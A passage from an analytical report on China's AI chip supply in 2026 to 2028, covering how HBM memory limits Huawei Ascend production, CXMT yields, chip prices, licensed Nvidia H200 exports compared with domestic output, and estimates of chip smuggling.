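The ninefold advantage also depends on the memory capacity of Nvidia's unfinished Rubin Ultra, which Epoch AI expects to make up most of the company's 2028 output. Epoch AI assumes each chip will have 256 GB. Early reports put the figure at 1 TB, and recent ones go as low as 192 GB because Nvidia is also short of memory. At 1 TB per chip, the same supply of HBM would be enough for only a quarter as many chips, and the gap with Huawei would be closer to 25 times than 100. The gap would still be large, but the exact multiple for 2028 is unreliable.

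Smuggling memory would help Huawei more than any other change in the model. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028. Because memory limits production, output rises in proportion, from just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI calls this amount of smuggled memory implausibly large, as it would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte. The supply of logic dies would probably also limit output. If the 960DT needs four dies of the 950's size, 11 million of them would take about 90,000 wafers a month at the defect density used in the last section, more than SMIC's forecast advanced capacity for 2027.

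The projection for 2030 is much rougher. Epoch AI optimistically assumes that China will make 2 million memory wafers a month at the end of that year, with 30% going to HBM. That would be 18 times the HBM capacity Epoch AI expects at the end of 2026, enough for Huawei to make 12 to 18 million H100e, or 12–18% of what Nvidia makes in 2028.

Epoch AI had no specifications for the Ascend 980, the chip it expects Huawei to be making then, and assumed 16 PFLOPS at FP4 and 384 GB of memory. The September roadmap lists the same memory but 28 PFLOPS at FP4 and 7.2 at FP8, according to ServerNews. Using the roadmap's FP4 figure would raise the range to 21–32 million H100e. Using its FP8 figure would lower the range to about 11–16 million, because a chip with 16 PFLOPS at FP4 would normally do 8 at FP8, more than the roadmap's 7.2.

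### Chips without HBM

Huawei can avoid the HBM shortage by using other memory, as it seems to have done with the 950PR. Giving those 750,000 chips HBM would have taken another 3.75 million stacks at four per chip, nearly twice what Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make in the whole year. By early 2026, CXMT was already producing large amounts of LPDDR, a slower type of memory, and the 950PR may use a custom version of it.

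The 950PR has less memory bandwidth than the 950DT. In the earlier example of a single user and a 70 GB model, it could generate at most 23 tokens a second, compared with at most 57 for the 950DT. Lower bandwidth slows prefill much less, and Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia sells a broadly similar product, the RTX Pro 6000, with the same bandwidth and FP4 speed.

Patel and colleagues had dismissed this option because they thought slower memory was unsuitable for large-scale inference and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from answers it generates itself. They are right about decode, which takes up much of the time in both, but Huawei can partly avoid the problem by running prefill on one set of chips and decode on another. This requires enough 950DTs for decode. If those are late or scarce, customers will have to generate text on 950PRs at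 well under half the speed.

The September version of Huawei's roadmap includes a chip with slower memory, the 960PR, although Epoch AI wrote that the roadmap through 2029 showed no intention of using such memory again. According to ServerNews, the 960PR is due in the third quarter of 2027 and has 192 GB of memory at 2.4 TB/s. That is a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth, while the 950PR has 40% of the 950DT's. If the 960PR, like the 950PR, does without HBM, Epoch AI's domestic case understates what Huawei can build from Chinese parts in 2027 and 2028, though the additional chips would mostly be for prefill.

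### CXMT's output so far

By the autumn of 2026, CXMT was behind both forecasts. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation used in the H200. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* described this as risk production, meaning early batches made before the process is fully proven, and said mass production was possible in 2027.

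Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), published in late October, gives the most detail. Two people familiar with the matter put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20–30%, compared with around 70% at the South Korean market leader SK Hynix. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. One of the sources said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3, in tests.

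Yields can be so low because losses compound with each layer in a stack. If all the losses came from adding layers, a 25% yield on an eight-layer stack would mean that each layer succeeds 84% of the time, while a 70% yield would mean 96%. At 84% per layer, only about one twelve-layer stack in eight would work. This fits Epoch AI's view that the first 950DTs will have eight-layer stacks and 96 GB instead of the advertised 144 GB. Some of the losses also come from bad dies, however, and Reuters doesn't say whether its figure covers dies or whole stacks.

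These reports are about HBM3E, so CXMT could in principle have been making older HBM in larger amounts. But Downing (2026) wrote in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* at the end of November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet. That is hard to reconcile with the 1.4 million stacks that Epoch AI's model requires from CXMT, and even harder with 2 million. Each of the 950DT's four stacks also has to deliver 1 TB/s, a quarter more than each of the six in an H200, which would be difficult for memory that performs like HBM3.

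The error would be small for 2026. If Huawei got no usable Chinese HBM, Epoch AI's total would fall from 1.5 million chips (880,000 H100e) to 1.26 million (about 760,000 H100e). The error would be larger in later years. If CXMT's ramp runs a year late, Huawei would have only about half as many HBM wafers for its 2028 chips.

Huawei says it designed the 950DT's memory, HiZQ 2.0, itself, but Downing points out that it hasn't named the manufacturer. CXMT, XMC or a factory close to Huawei could be making it, and some of it could be foreign memory under a Huawei name. Huawei does seem to be doing serious design work. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company will present a custom HBM design in February 2027 with a data interface twice as wide as that of HBM4, the newest standard. But a conference paper is not evidence of production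 volume, which Huawei lacks.

### Prices

In September 2026, Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported that Huawei, Cambricon and others had sharply raised their prices. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) and 观察者网 relay the figures:

| Chip | Earlier price | September 2026 price | Increase |
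|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | not reported | above 250,000 yuan ($37,255) | 20–50% in two months |
| Ascend 950PR | about 60,000 yuan | above 80,000 yuan | at least 33% since early 2026 |
| Ascend 910C | about 90,000 yuan | above 110,000 yuan | at least 22% since early 2026 |
| Cambricon 690 | not reported | not reported | 20–30% in two months |

The 950DT and 690 prices are quotes for chips that were not yet on general sale. When a Chinese newspaper asked Cambricon about the report, the company replied that it had published no news of a price increase.

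We can infer which part is scarce from the price gap between the two 950s, though not from a rising price alone. They have the same logic die, so if logic were the main shortage, their prices should be fairly close, but the 950DT costs about three times as much, a difference of 170,000 yuan or roughly $25,000. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Shenzhen broker quoted in November put the price of a single unit of HBM3E at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At that price, four stacks cost $16,000, or $20,000 after allowing for packaging failures. Memory could therefore account for most of the difference, and the rest may be profit on a chip that many customers want.

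An HBM shortage explains the 950PR's price less well. That price rose by a third, more than the 910C's, although the 950PR probably has no HBM. Ordinary memory was also scarce in 2026, which may have raised the price, or customers who couldn't get a 950DT may have bought 950PRs instead. The general price rise is therefore weaker evidence of an HBM shortage than the premium for the 950DT.

The prices also allow a rough check on the 2026 mix. At their prices early in the year, 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would bring in about $12.5 billion, slightly more than the $12 billion that Huawei reportedly expected from its orders for all AI processors. Another 320,000 950DTs would add at least $8 billion at the lowest price consistent with the reported increase. Huawei may therefore have expected to deliver few 950DTs before 2027, which would fit the state of CXMT's production. It may instead give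 large discounts and keep many chips for its own cloud business, or the orders behind the $12 billion may have been incomplete.

Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT cost $20,000, which gave the chip as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. At $37,255, it offers only about half as much. The $15 per gigabyte for smuggled memory is also out of date. It was reasonable for 2025, since a 24 GB stack would have cost $360 at that rate, but $4,000 for a stack of 24 or 36 GB is $111 to $167 per gigabyte. If smugglers had sold all their 2026 memory at the November price, the revenue that Epoch AI converts into 80,000 950DTs would have bought enough memory for only about 7,000. The true number is probably between the two, because prices rose during the year. The tenfold smuggling case would cost roughly $300 billion to $450 billion.

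### Memory for the Ascend 960DT

The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* provides the most direct evidence that Huawei doesn't expect enough Chinese HBM. According to Stan's account of it, Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. ServerNews reports that the chip will launch in the first quarter of 2027, so Huawei would be relying on banned imports just when, in the models, Chinese HBM replaces the stockpile.

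Stan also describes how the memory enters China. US rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but whether a finished package can be exported depends on its processor. One smuggler therefore designs processors too weak to be useful in a data centre, and packaging companies elsewhere in Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them. The packages travel legally to Hong Kong, and couriers carry them into the mainland in luggage and car boots. Workshops there heat each package until the solder softens, lift off the memory and throw the processor away. Many stacks crack or warp, so Huawei can use fewer stacks than cross the border.

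The account relies on smugglers, Huawei customers and other people close to the supply chain, and it includes no shipment volumes. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix says it hasn't supplied Huawei since 2020. Still, it would be odd for a manufacturer with a reliable source of a part to ask its customers to supply it, and Reuters separately heard that Chinese chipmakers were increasingly turning to unofficial channels.

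Building many chips with smuggled memory would be expensive. A 960DT needs eight 36 GB stacks. At $4,000 each, they cost $32,000, almost as much as the quoted price of a complete 950DT. All the smuggled memory in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would be enough for about 27,000 960DTs. To make 100,000, Huawei and its customers would need a million working stacks, assuming that a fifth of the packages fail, and would pay about $4 billion for them.

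## Licensed H200s set against Ascend output

If all delivered, the AI chips that the US had approved for China by May 2026 would have added about as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from all the Ascend chips Huawei makes that year. The H200s that Nvidia reported selling in one quarter add about a tenth as much. The main published comparisons give far higher ratios of Nvidia to Ascend computing power because analysts made them in December 2025, before anyone knew how many H200s the US would license or China would let in.

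### The administration's case for the sales

The officials who supported H200 sales argued that Huawei already had a comparable product, the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. They also expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to the House China Select Committee's letter to Lutnick. If they were right on both counts, refusing to sell H200s would cost Nvidia revenue without keeping much computing power out of China.

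On paper, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 outperforms Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The CloudMatrix 384 has a combined TPP of about 4.8 million (384 × 12,500), while an NVL72 with B300 chips has 2.6 million at FP8 or 3.9 million at FP4. Huawei's system therefore has 1.2 to 1.9 times the TPP, though it needs more than five times as many chips. Its advantage over H200 systems is larger because Nvidia currently connects H200s over its fastest network in groups of only eight, according to IFP. A buyer would need about 38 of those groups to match the TPP of one CloudMatrix 384, and the links between groups would be slower.

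McGuire had already conceded much of this in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a 2025 interview, saying that US government analysts had assumed since 2024 that China could combine many weaker chips without losing performance. McGuire's objection was that Huawei couldn't build many such systems. In the later article, McGuire calculates that even on aggressive assumptions Huawei would make under 5,000 CloudMatrix 384s and about 600 of the larger Atlas 950 SuperPoDs by 2027, against almost 300,000 comparable Nvidia racks.

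Counting systems exaggerates the gap because a SuperPoD holds 8,192 chips and an Nvidia rack holds 72. By TPP, Huawei's systems in that scenario equal about 24,000 racks of B300s at FP8, so the ratio is about 12 to 1 instead of more than 50 to 1. The ratio rises again once Nvidia's racks hold newer chips.

The officials' forecast of Huawei's output is harder to defend, although it is plausible for logic dies alone. In the interview, McGuire deliberately made generous assumptions of a 30% die yield, a 75% packaging yield and half of China's advanced wafers going to Ascends. Patel and colleagues' capacity estimate implies that SMIC could process 630,000 wafers in 2026, enough for 2.8 million 910Cs under those assumptions. McGuire's pessimistic assumptions (a 10% die yield, a 50% packaging yield and a quarter of the wafers) allow only about 315,000.

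Memory is the bigger obstacle. Three million 910Cs need at least 24 million HBM stacks, nearly twice the stockpile of foreign-made stacks before Huawei started using it, and Chinese-made memory could add little. The officials' number would have required smuggling on an enormous scale.

McGuire also told ChinaTalk that if Washington allows only chips slightly better than China's best, American companies that want to sell in China benefit from exaggerating what Huawei can do. The memory figures are a much stronger reason to doubt the forecast than this incentive.

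The officials' argument also depended on limiting the number of H200s. The forecast 3 million 910Cs would supply about 2.4 million H100e. Adding 880,000 H200s would increase China's supply by 37%, but adding 3 million would more than double it. So someone could agree with the officials about Huawei and still want a firm cap on sales.

### Three million H200s

McGuire modelled a scenario without much of a cap, in which Nvidia exports 3 million H200s to China in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. McGuire compared these exports with two cases for Huawei. The median case starts from 400,000 910Cs in 2025, which McGuire took to be the high end of public estimates, and the high case is twice the median case throughout. The table converts the chips into TPP, at 12,800 for a 910C, 8,000 for an Ascend 950 and 15,832 for an H200.

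| | Huawei, median case | Huawei, high case | H200 exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 chips | 400,000 910Cs | 800,000 910Cs | – |
| 2025 TPP | 5.1 billion | 10.2 billion | – |
| 2026 chips | 500,000 910Cs and 500,000 950s | 1 million of each | 3 million |
| 2026 TPP | 10.4 billion | 20.8 billion | 47.5 billion |
| 2027 chips | 2 million 950s | 4 million 950s | 4.5 million |
| 2027 TPP | 16 billion | 32 billion | 71.2 billion |

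In 2026 the H200s supply 4.6 times as much computing power as Huawei in the median case and 2.3 times as much in the high case. Huawei's high-case output for 2027 is a third below what the H200s supply in 2026. McGuire concludes that the exports would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make itself in a year until at least 2028 or 2029.

The published production figures stop at 2027, but the date is still easy to check. The Ascend 960, which should be widely available in 2028, has a TPP of 16,000. Huawei would need to make 3 million of them in a year to match the H200s alone, or 4.3 million to match the H200s plus its own high-case output in 2026. If it kept making 4 million chips a year and all of them were 960s, it would pass the H200s alone in 2028 but fall just short of the combined total. The conclusion therefore follows even from fairly optimistic assumptions about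 Huawei.

The assumptions about Huawei have held up well. Epoch AI's median mix for 2026 totals 13.9 billion TPP, between McGuire's two cases, and its 1.5 million chips are exactly halfway between them. Measuring memory bandwidth instead of TPP wouldn't change the result much. Three million H200s, at 4.8 TB/s each, have two to three times the total bandwidth of Huawei's high-case output, depending on how many of the 950s have the faster memory.

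McGuire presents 3 million H200s as a modest number because they would provide only about 9% of the computing power Nvidia produces in 2026, while China had supplied 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. But the article also assumes that Nvidia makes 6.75 million chips that year, and 3 million H200s would equal 44% of that number. The share of computing power is lower because Nvidia's newer chips are several times as fast. At the reported price of $27,000 each, the H200s would cost Chinese buyers $81 billion, and they would contain 18 million HBM stacks at a time when Nvidia was short of memory too.

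Companies may well have wanted to trade on that scale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee found requests to sell 3.4 million chips, although some requests may overlap and the total includes AMD chips. BIS approved about a quarter of that number, and at most 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's.

Putting the approvals into McGuire's model would shrink a two-to-three-year boost to about a year at most. Even if all 879,868 approved chips were H200s, they would supply 13.9 billion TPP, less than Huawei alone would make in 2027 in the median case or in 2026 in the high case. The roughly 89,000 H200s estimated from Nvidia's reported quarterly sales would supply 1.4 billion TPP, or 14% of Huawei's 2026 output in the median case and 7% in the high case.

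The chips approved and delivered would also fill much smaller data centres than the article describes. McGuire divided the 3 million chips equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, which would have given each company 750,000 H200s. That is nearly three times the 275,000 H200 equivalents in Colossus, the xAI data centre in Memphis that the article treats as the largest then operating. The largest Nvidia approval for a single buyer in the May tables was 75,000 chips, about a quarter of Colossus. The 10,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent each received in August were less than 4% of Colossus.

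McGuire, who didn't expect Beijing to be the obstacle, called China's refusal to import H20s "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. But Beijing also restricted the H200 after Washington had agreed to allow its sale. It might have continued the tactic with a new aim, but whether or not it did, buyers received few chips.

### IFP's export scenarios

IFP approached the question through Chinese spending. Its report, published a day before Trump's announcement, estimates how much more computing power the United States would get than China from chips made in 2026. Its nine scenarios differ in the number of chips Washington allows, the strength of Chinese demand and whether production for China takes capacity away from American buyers. The table gives the American lead with no exports and with unrestricted H200 sales.

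| Scenario | Lead counted at FP8 | Lead if US companies use FP4 |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
| Unrestricted H200 sales, high end | 4.0 times | 6.7 times |
| Unrestricted H200 sales, low end | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |

The report gives inconsistent figures for the unrestricted cases. Its summary has a single range of 6.7 to 1.2 times, while the body has two, 4.0 to 1.3 and 6.7 to 2.1. According to the body, both ranges assume American companies use FP4. They can't both assume this, because FP4 speeds up Blackwells but not H200s and so must increase the American lead. The table therefore uses the body's figures and treats 4.0 to 1.3 as the FP8 result. The summary seems to have merged the two ranges, and its 1.2 is probably the body's 1.3 before a late correction or a rounding change.

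The effect of FP4 without exports is simple to reproduce. IFP assumes that 70% of American computing power can use 4-bit arithmetic: Nvidia's 63% and another 7% from Google's chips. This triples the speed of that part:

30% + 70% × 3 = 2.4 times as much computing power

Multiplying 21 by 2.4 gives 50, close to the published 49. With unrestricted sales, FP4 multiplies the lead by only 1.6 to 1.7, probably because IFP expects China to smuggle in some Blackwells in these scenarios, and those would also run three times as fast. The smaller increase would fit if smuggled Blackwells made up between a fifth and a quarter of China's new computing power, which is a large share to assume.

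For demand, IFP starts with what China would have spent on Blackwells if it could buy them and assumes it would spend the same on H200s. That money would buy less. An eight-chip B300 server does 36 PFLOPS at FP8 and an H200 server does 16, so matching one B300 server takes 2.25 H200 servers. IFP puts 71% of the cost of a B300 cluster into servers, 19% into networking and 10% into energy, and uses cloud rental prices of $41.24 and $22.58 an hour to compare server costs. The equivalent H200 cluster then costs:

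servers: 71% × 2.25 × (22.58 ÷ 41.24) = 87%

networking: 19% × 2.25 = 43%

energy: 10% × 2.25 × (10.2 kW ÷ 15.1 kW) = 15%

total: 145% of the cost of the B300 cluster

IFP estimates that training on H200s costs about 50% more than training on B300s, so the same budget buys about 70% as much computing power (1 ÷ 1.45). If developers can use the B300's full FP4 speed, matching one B300 server takes 6.75 H200 servers. The H200 cluster then costs more than four times as much, and the same budget buys only about 20% as much computing power.

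The Chinese government could pay part of the difference. IFP assumes subsidies of up to $15 billion in each scenario and notes that this wouldn't close the cost gap in any of them. The extra cost is about 31% of the price of an H200 cluster (45 ÷ 145), so $15 billion would close the gap on up to $48 billion of spending. IFP must therefore have assumed that China would spend more than that. Nvidia's actual sales of $2.4 billion in a quarter are far lower, even allowing for the energy and most of the networking, which they exclude.

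IFP expected Chinese companies to buy large numbers of H200s, partly because Beijing had not restricted that chip as of December 2025. IFP may have judged the companies correctly, since Tencent and others applied for H200s, but its model had no variable for the Chinese government rejecting the chips.

Newer figures give a rough idea of how many chips lie behind IFP's scenarios. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026. If 75% goes to American buyers, the share IFP later assumed for the H200, they get 17 million H100e, about 20 times Huawei's output. That is close to IFP's FP8 estimate without exports, even though it leaves out all the other chipmakers in both countries. Adding H200s to the Chinese side reduces the lead as follows:

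| H200s delivered to China | American lead at FP8 |
|---|---|
| None | 20 times |
| 89,000 (one quarter's sales) | 18 times |
| 879,868 (all approved chips) | 10 times |
| 3 million (McGuire) | 4.4 times |

McGuire's 3 million therefore gives almost the same lead as the high end of IFP's unrestricted range, 4.0 times. Reducing the lead to 1.3 times would take about 7 million H100e of imports, even if every H100e sent to China meant one less for American buyers. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips of all kinds in 2026. IFP's low end is a useful warning of what an unlimited policy could theoretically allow, but it was never a likely outcome for 2026.

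### Approvals, sales and deliveries against Huawei's output

No published study seems to have repeated the comparison with the 2026 licence and sales records. The table below does so, dividing the computing power of the imported chips by Huawei's output for the year. A value of 1 means that they are equal. It treats every imported chip as an H200, and uses three figures for Huawei:

- about 0.12 million H100e, the part of its 2026 output that relies on Chinese-made HBM
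- 0.88 million, Epoch AI's median for all its chips
- about 4 million, for the 5 million 910Cs that Patel and colleagues thought possible with unlimited memory

| Huawei output in 2026 | Unit | Million H100 equivalents | 3 million H200s (McGuire) | 879,868 approved chips | 580,000 chips (most Nvidia approvals) | 89,000 sold in one quarter | 30,000–60,000 delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
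| Chinese HBM only | arithmetic | 0.12 | 25 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Chinese HBM only | bandwidth | 0.29 | 15 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Median, all memory | arithmetic | 0.88 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.03–0.07 |
| Median, all memory | bandwidth | 1.15 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.04–0.07 |
| Unlimited memory | arithmetic | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Unlimited memory | bandwidth | 4.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.02 |

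The column for all approvals is slightly too low because it counts AMD's chips as H200s. If the approvals included the largest number of AMD chips consistent with the records, each at the January policy's limits for TPP and bandwidth, they would total 1.1 million H100e measured by arithmetic performance and 1.6 million measured by bandwidth. The ratios in the median rows would then be 1.2 and 1.4.

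The sales column compares one quarter of Nvidia's sales with a full year of Huawei's output. Huawei's median output averages 220,000 H100e a quarter, so Nvidia's licensed sales in the three months to late October were worth about 40% of what Huawei made. At that pace, they would have added substantially to China's supply. But Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping the chips, AsiaOne reported. The year's total, including the rougher estimate for the previous quarter, is therefore likely to stay near 106,000 to 136,000 chips, or 12–15% of Huawei's annual output, and some of those chips never entered the mainland.

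### What moves the ratio

Whether compute is measured by arithmetic speed or by bandwidth matters much less here than it does for the H20. It matters most when Huawei has only Chinese HBM, because all the chips in that case are 950DTs, which have a lot of bandwidth for their arithmetic speed. Even then, the ratio changes by a factor of only 1.7. In the median rows, the two measures agree to within about 10%.

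Several other adjustments are also small. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C to be only 60% as good as an H100 in practice, although its specifications suggest about 80%. Using 60% reduces Huawei's median output to 0.80 million H100e and raises the ratio for approved chips to 1.1. Counting other Chinese makers lowers the ratio. If Huawei provides about 80% of China's domestic AI computing power, as Epoch AI assumes, the national total is 1.1 million H100e and the ratio is 0.8. If Huawei's share is only 64%, as the calculation from IDC's card counts suggested for 2025, the ratio is 0.6.

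The three figures for Huawei's output represent different things. The lowest is what Huawei could make without foreign HBM or the slower memory in the 950PR, and the highest is what its logic supply might allow if memory were plentiful. Going from one to the other changes the ratio by a factor of 33, which makes Huawei's output appear to be the most important assumption. Only the median is an estimate of what Huawei will actually make in 2026, and the range around it is less than twofold. Huawei would still make about 0.76 million H100e if it got no usable Chinese HBM. At the top of Epoch AI's confidence interval, it would reach 6% of Nvidia's output, or roughly 1.4 million H100e if Nvidia's total is right.

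The 2026 ratio of H200 to Ascend computing power depends mostly on whether an analyst counts approved, sold or delivered H200s. Compared with counting approved chips, counting sold chips divides the ratio by ten, and counting delivered chips divides it by 15 to 29. The approved chips, which show what US policy allowed, would have doubled China's supply of new computing power. Delivered chips increased it by 3–7%, which is closer to what Chinese developers had available by early November.

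Over a longer period, Huawei's memory supply matters more. The stockpile of foreign memory that supports much of its 2026 output is nearly gone, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just under 1 million H100e with Chinese HBM in 2028. The chips Washington had approved by May 2026 would supply nearly as much, so McGuire's date of 2028 could still be right even if China receives less than a third of the 3 million H200s. This assumes that Huawei has to rely on Chinese HBM and that Beijing admits all the approved chips.

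## What licensed chips add and what they replace

The published comparisons add H200 imports to Huawei's output, which assumes that imports don't change China's other sources of computing power. But companies that receive H200s might buy fewer Huawei Ascend chips, buy fewer smuggled chips, or let contracts to rent computing power in Malaysia lapse, in which case China's total would grow by less than the shipments.

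### Ascend chips

IFP argued in December 2025 that H200 sales would add to China's supply without replacing Ascends, because Chinese factories can't make enough AI chips to meet demand. McGuire's case for the controls depends on the same point. Suppose Tencent receives H200s and cancels an order for 10,000 Ascends. If other customers are waiting, Huawei sells the chips to them and makes as many as before. Huawei's output depends on how much memory it can get, and Tencent's H200s don't change that.

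Nvidia and the officials who supported selling H200s argue that the sales take revenue and developers away from Huawei. Companies that can buy Nvidia's chips keep writing software for them, and Huawei has less to invest in its next generation of chips. This argument is compatible with IFP's, because IFP's is mostly about Huawei's current Ascend production and Nvidia's is about later years.

The evidence from 2026 favours IFP's view of current output. According to IFP's later study, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, with over twice the computing power Epoch AI expects from all of Huawei's chips that year. Huawei's admission in September that it couldn't meet demand and its price rises also support this view, though the price rises would be stronger evidence if more than a few H200s had arrived by then.

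But unmet demand has a limit. Some of the two million orders may have been duplicates, and a company that got all the H200s it wanted might turn down Ascends it would otherwise have accepted. IFP's argument is therefore convincing for the tens of thousands of chips delivered and probably for the 880,000 approved, but less convincing for the 3 million in McGuire's scenario.

The H20 provides an earlier test of whether licensed chips replace domestic ones. In 2024, Nvidia sold about twice as many H20s as Huawei shipped Ascends. Huawei had far more TSMC dies that year than it used, so it may have lost some sales to the H20. But Huawei could package the leftover dies in 2025, so any lost sales would only have delayed those Ascends.

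Chinese officials also limit how far buyers can switch to Nvidia chips. According to IFP, they restrict American AI chips in critical infrastructure, and in 2025 they banned imports of the H20 and the RTX 6000D, another weakened Nvidia chip, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives. IFP expected procurement mandates to sustain demand for Chinese chips regardless of US export policy. A buyer under such a mandate must buy an Ascend or another Chinese chip even when H200s are available, so H200 sales can't displace that purchase.

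The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes selective import approval as a source of leverage for Beijing. Because private companies had to explain how many H200s they wanted and why, officials could admit the chips only for work that Ascends couldn't do or that Huawei couldn't supply. Imports limited in this way would displace very few Ascends.

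Still, Chinese officials would have less reason to keep H200s out if they were certain that the chips would never take sales from Huawei. The import limits suggest that Beijing takes Nvidia's argument about the long run seriously. Officials may also have wanted a better deal from Washington, or feared relying on a supplier that could stop shipping, as Nvidia did in November.

Market shares are weaker evidence of displacement. TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall, but that would not by itself show that Huawei is taking Nvidia's customers, because Huawei's share rises when Nvidia sells less, even if Huawei's output stays the same. Showing displacement would require evidence of unsold Ascends or of memory that Huawei had but didn't use, and there are no such reports for 2026.

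H200 sales would reduce Huawei's revenue even if Huawei sold every chip it made, because competition would hold down its prices. If H200 sales had kept Ascend prices 10% lower, Huawei would have lost about $1.2 billion of the $12 billion it reportedly expected from AI processors in 2026. That is a sixth of what Patel and colleagues estimate Huawei spent on chipmaking equipment in 2024. The government could replace the lost revenue, and extra money wouldn't quickly fix CXMT's low yields.

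The claim about developers is harder to judge. Blablová and Rahman expect Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is less stable. They also expect developers to train on Chinese chips, at extra cost, when they have to. A shortage of Nvidia chips therefore gives developers a reason to improve Huawei's software. H200 sales would remove that reason only if companies could count on getting more of them. Because Beijing approves imports case by case and Nvidia is no longer shipping, a careful company would keep adapting its models to Huawei's Ascend chips.

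### Smuggled Nvidia chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed estimate of smuggling, puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median, which excludes chips rented abroad, is about a third of all the AI computing power in China at the time. Smugglers moved about 480,000 H100e of the total in 2025 alone, more than twice what all of Nvidia's H20 sales had supplied by then.

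Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggled compute in two ways. The first started from indictments and press investigations of chips that left legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). The second multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each seemed to handle, which gave a median of 700,000 H100e. The two medians are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about what investigators missed. The first method assumes that authorities and journalists had found about a quarter of the smuggling, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%.

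Some of the known cases are also in dispute. In the largest, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100e. The second largest involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. As Grunewald (2026) recounts in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and couldn't find about 50,000 of its 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. The missing chips account for 111,000 of the roughly 282,000 H100e in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases, or about 40%. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

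Other evidence points to a total at least as high as Epoch AI's median. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to computing power, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100e through Malaysia alone. The gap could have causes other than smuggling, since customs offices often classify the same goods differently.

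Nanos, Patel, Sherman and colleagues at SemiAnalysis (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At the server power figures IFP used (10.2 kW for eight H200s and 15.1 kW for eight B300s), 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100e if all the chips were H200s, and about 1.8 million if all were B300s. Both totals are near the top of Epoch AI's interval or above it, though the SemiAnalysis figure probably includes chips smuggled in 2026. If it also covers cooling, the totals would be lower. Nvidia, by contrast, calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to a Tom's Hardware headline (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). That could be true of Nvidia's worldwide sales, since Epoch AI's median is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but it isn't true of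 China's supply.

Some direct evidence suggests that licensed chips replace smuggled ones. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion of chips between April and July 2025, when the US had restricted even the H20. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100e. Demand on the grey market seemed to fall when Washington lifted the restriction. Nobody published a figure for the fall, and Epoch AI doesn't know whether demand recovered after Beijing blocked the H20.

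Several things suggest that the H200 would replace only a small share of smuggled chips. Grey-market buyers especially want the B200, which does more than twice as much arithmetic as the H200. The American licences mostly went to a few very large companies, while many grey-market customers are smaller businesses and universities. Alibaba or Tencent could rent H200s to them, however. Smugglers can also cut their prices. Epoch AI says smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so sellers could cut their prices by a third to a half before going below it.

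### Computing rented abroad

Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Until November 2026 this was generally legal, Grunewald explains, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China. Megaspeed, for example, installed Nvidia servers in South-East Asia and rented them to Alibaba. Under a rule dating from November 2023, a Chinese company needed an American licence to buy the same servers for its own data centre abroad, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

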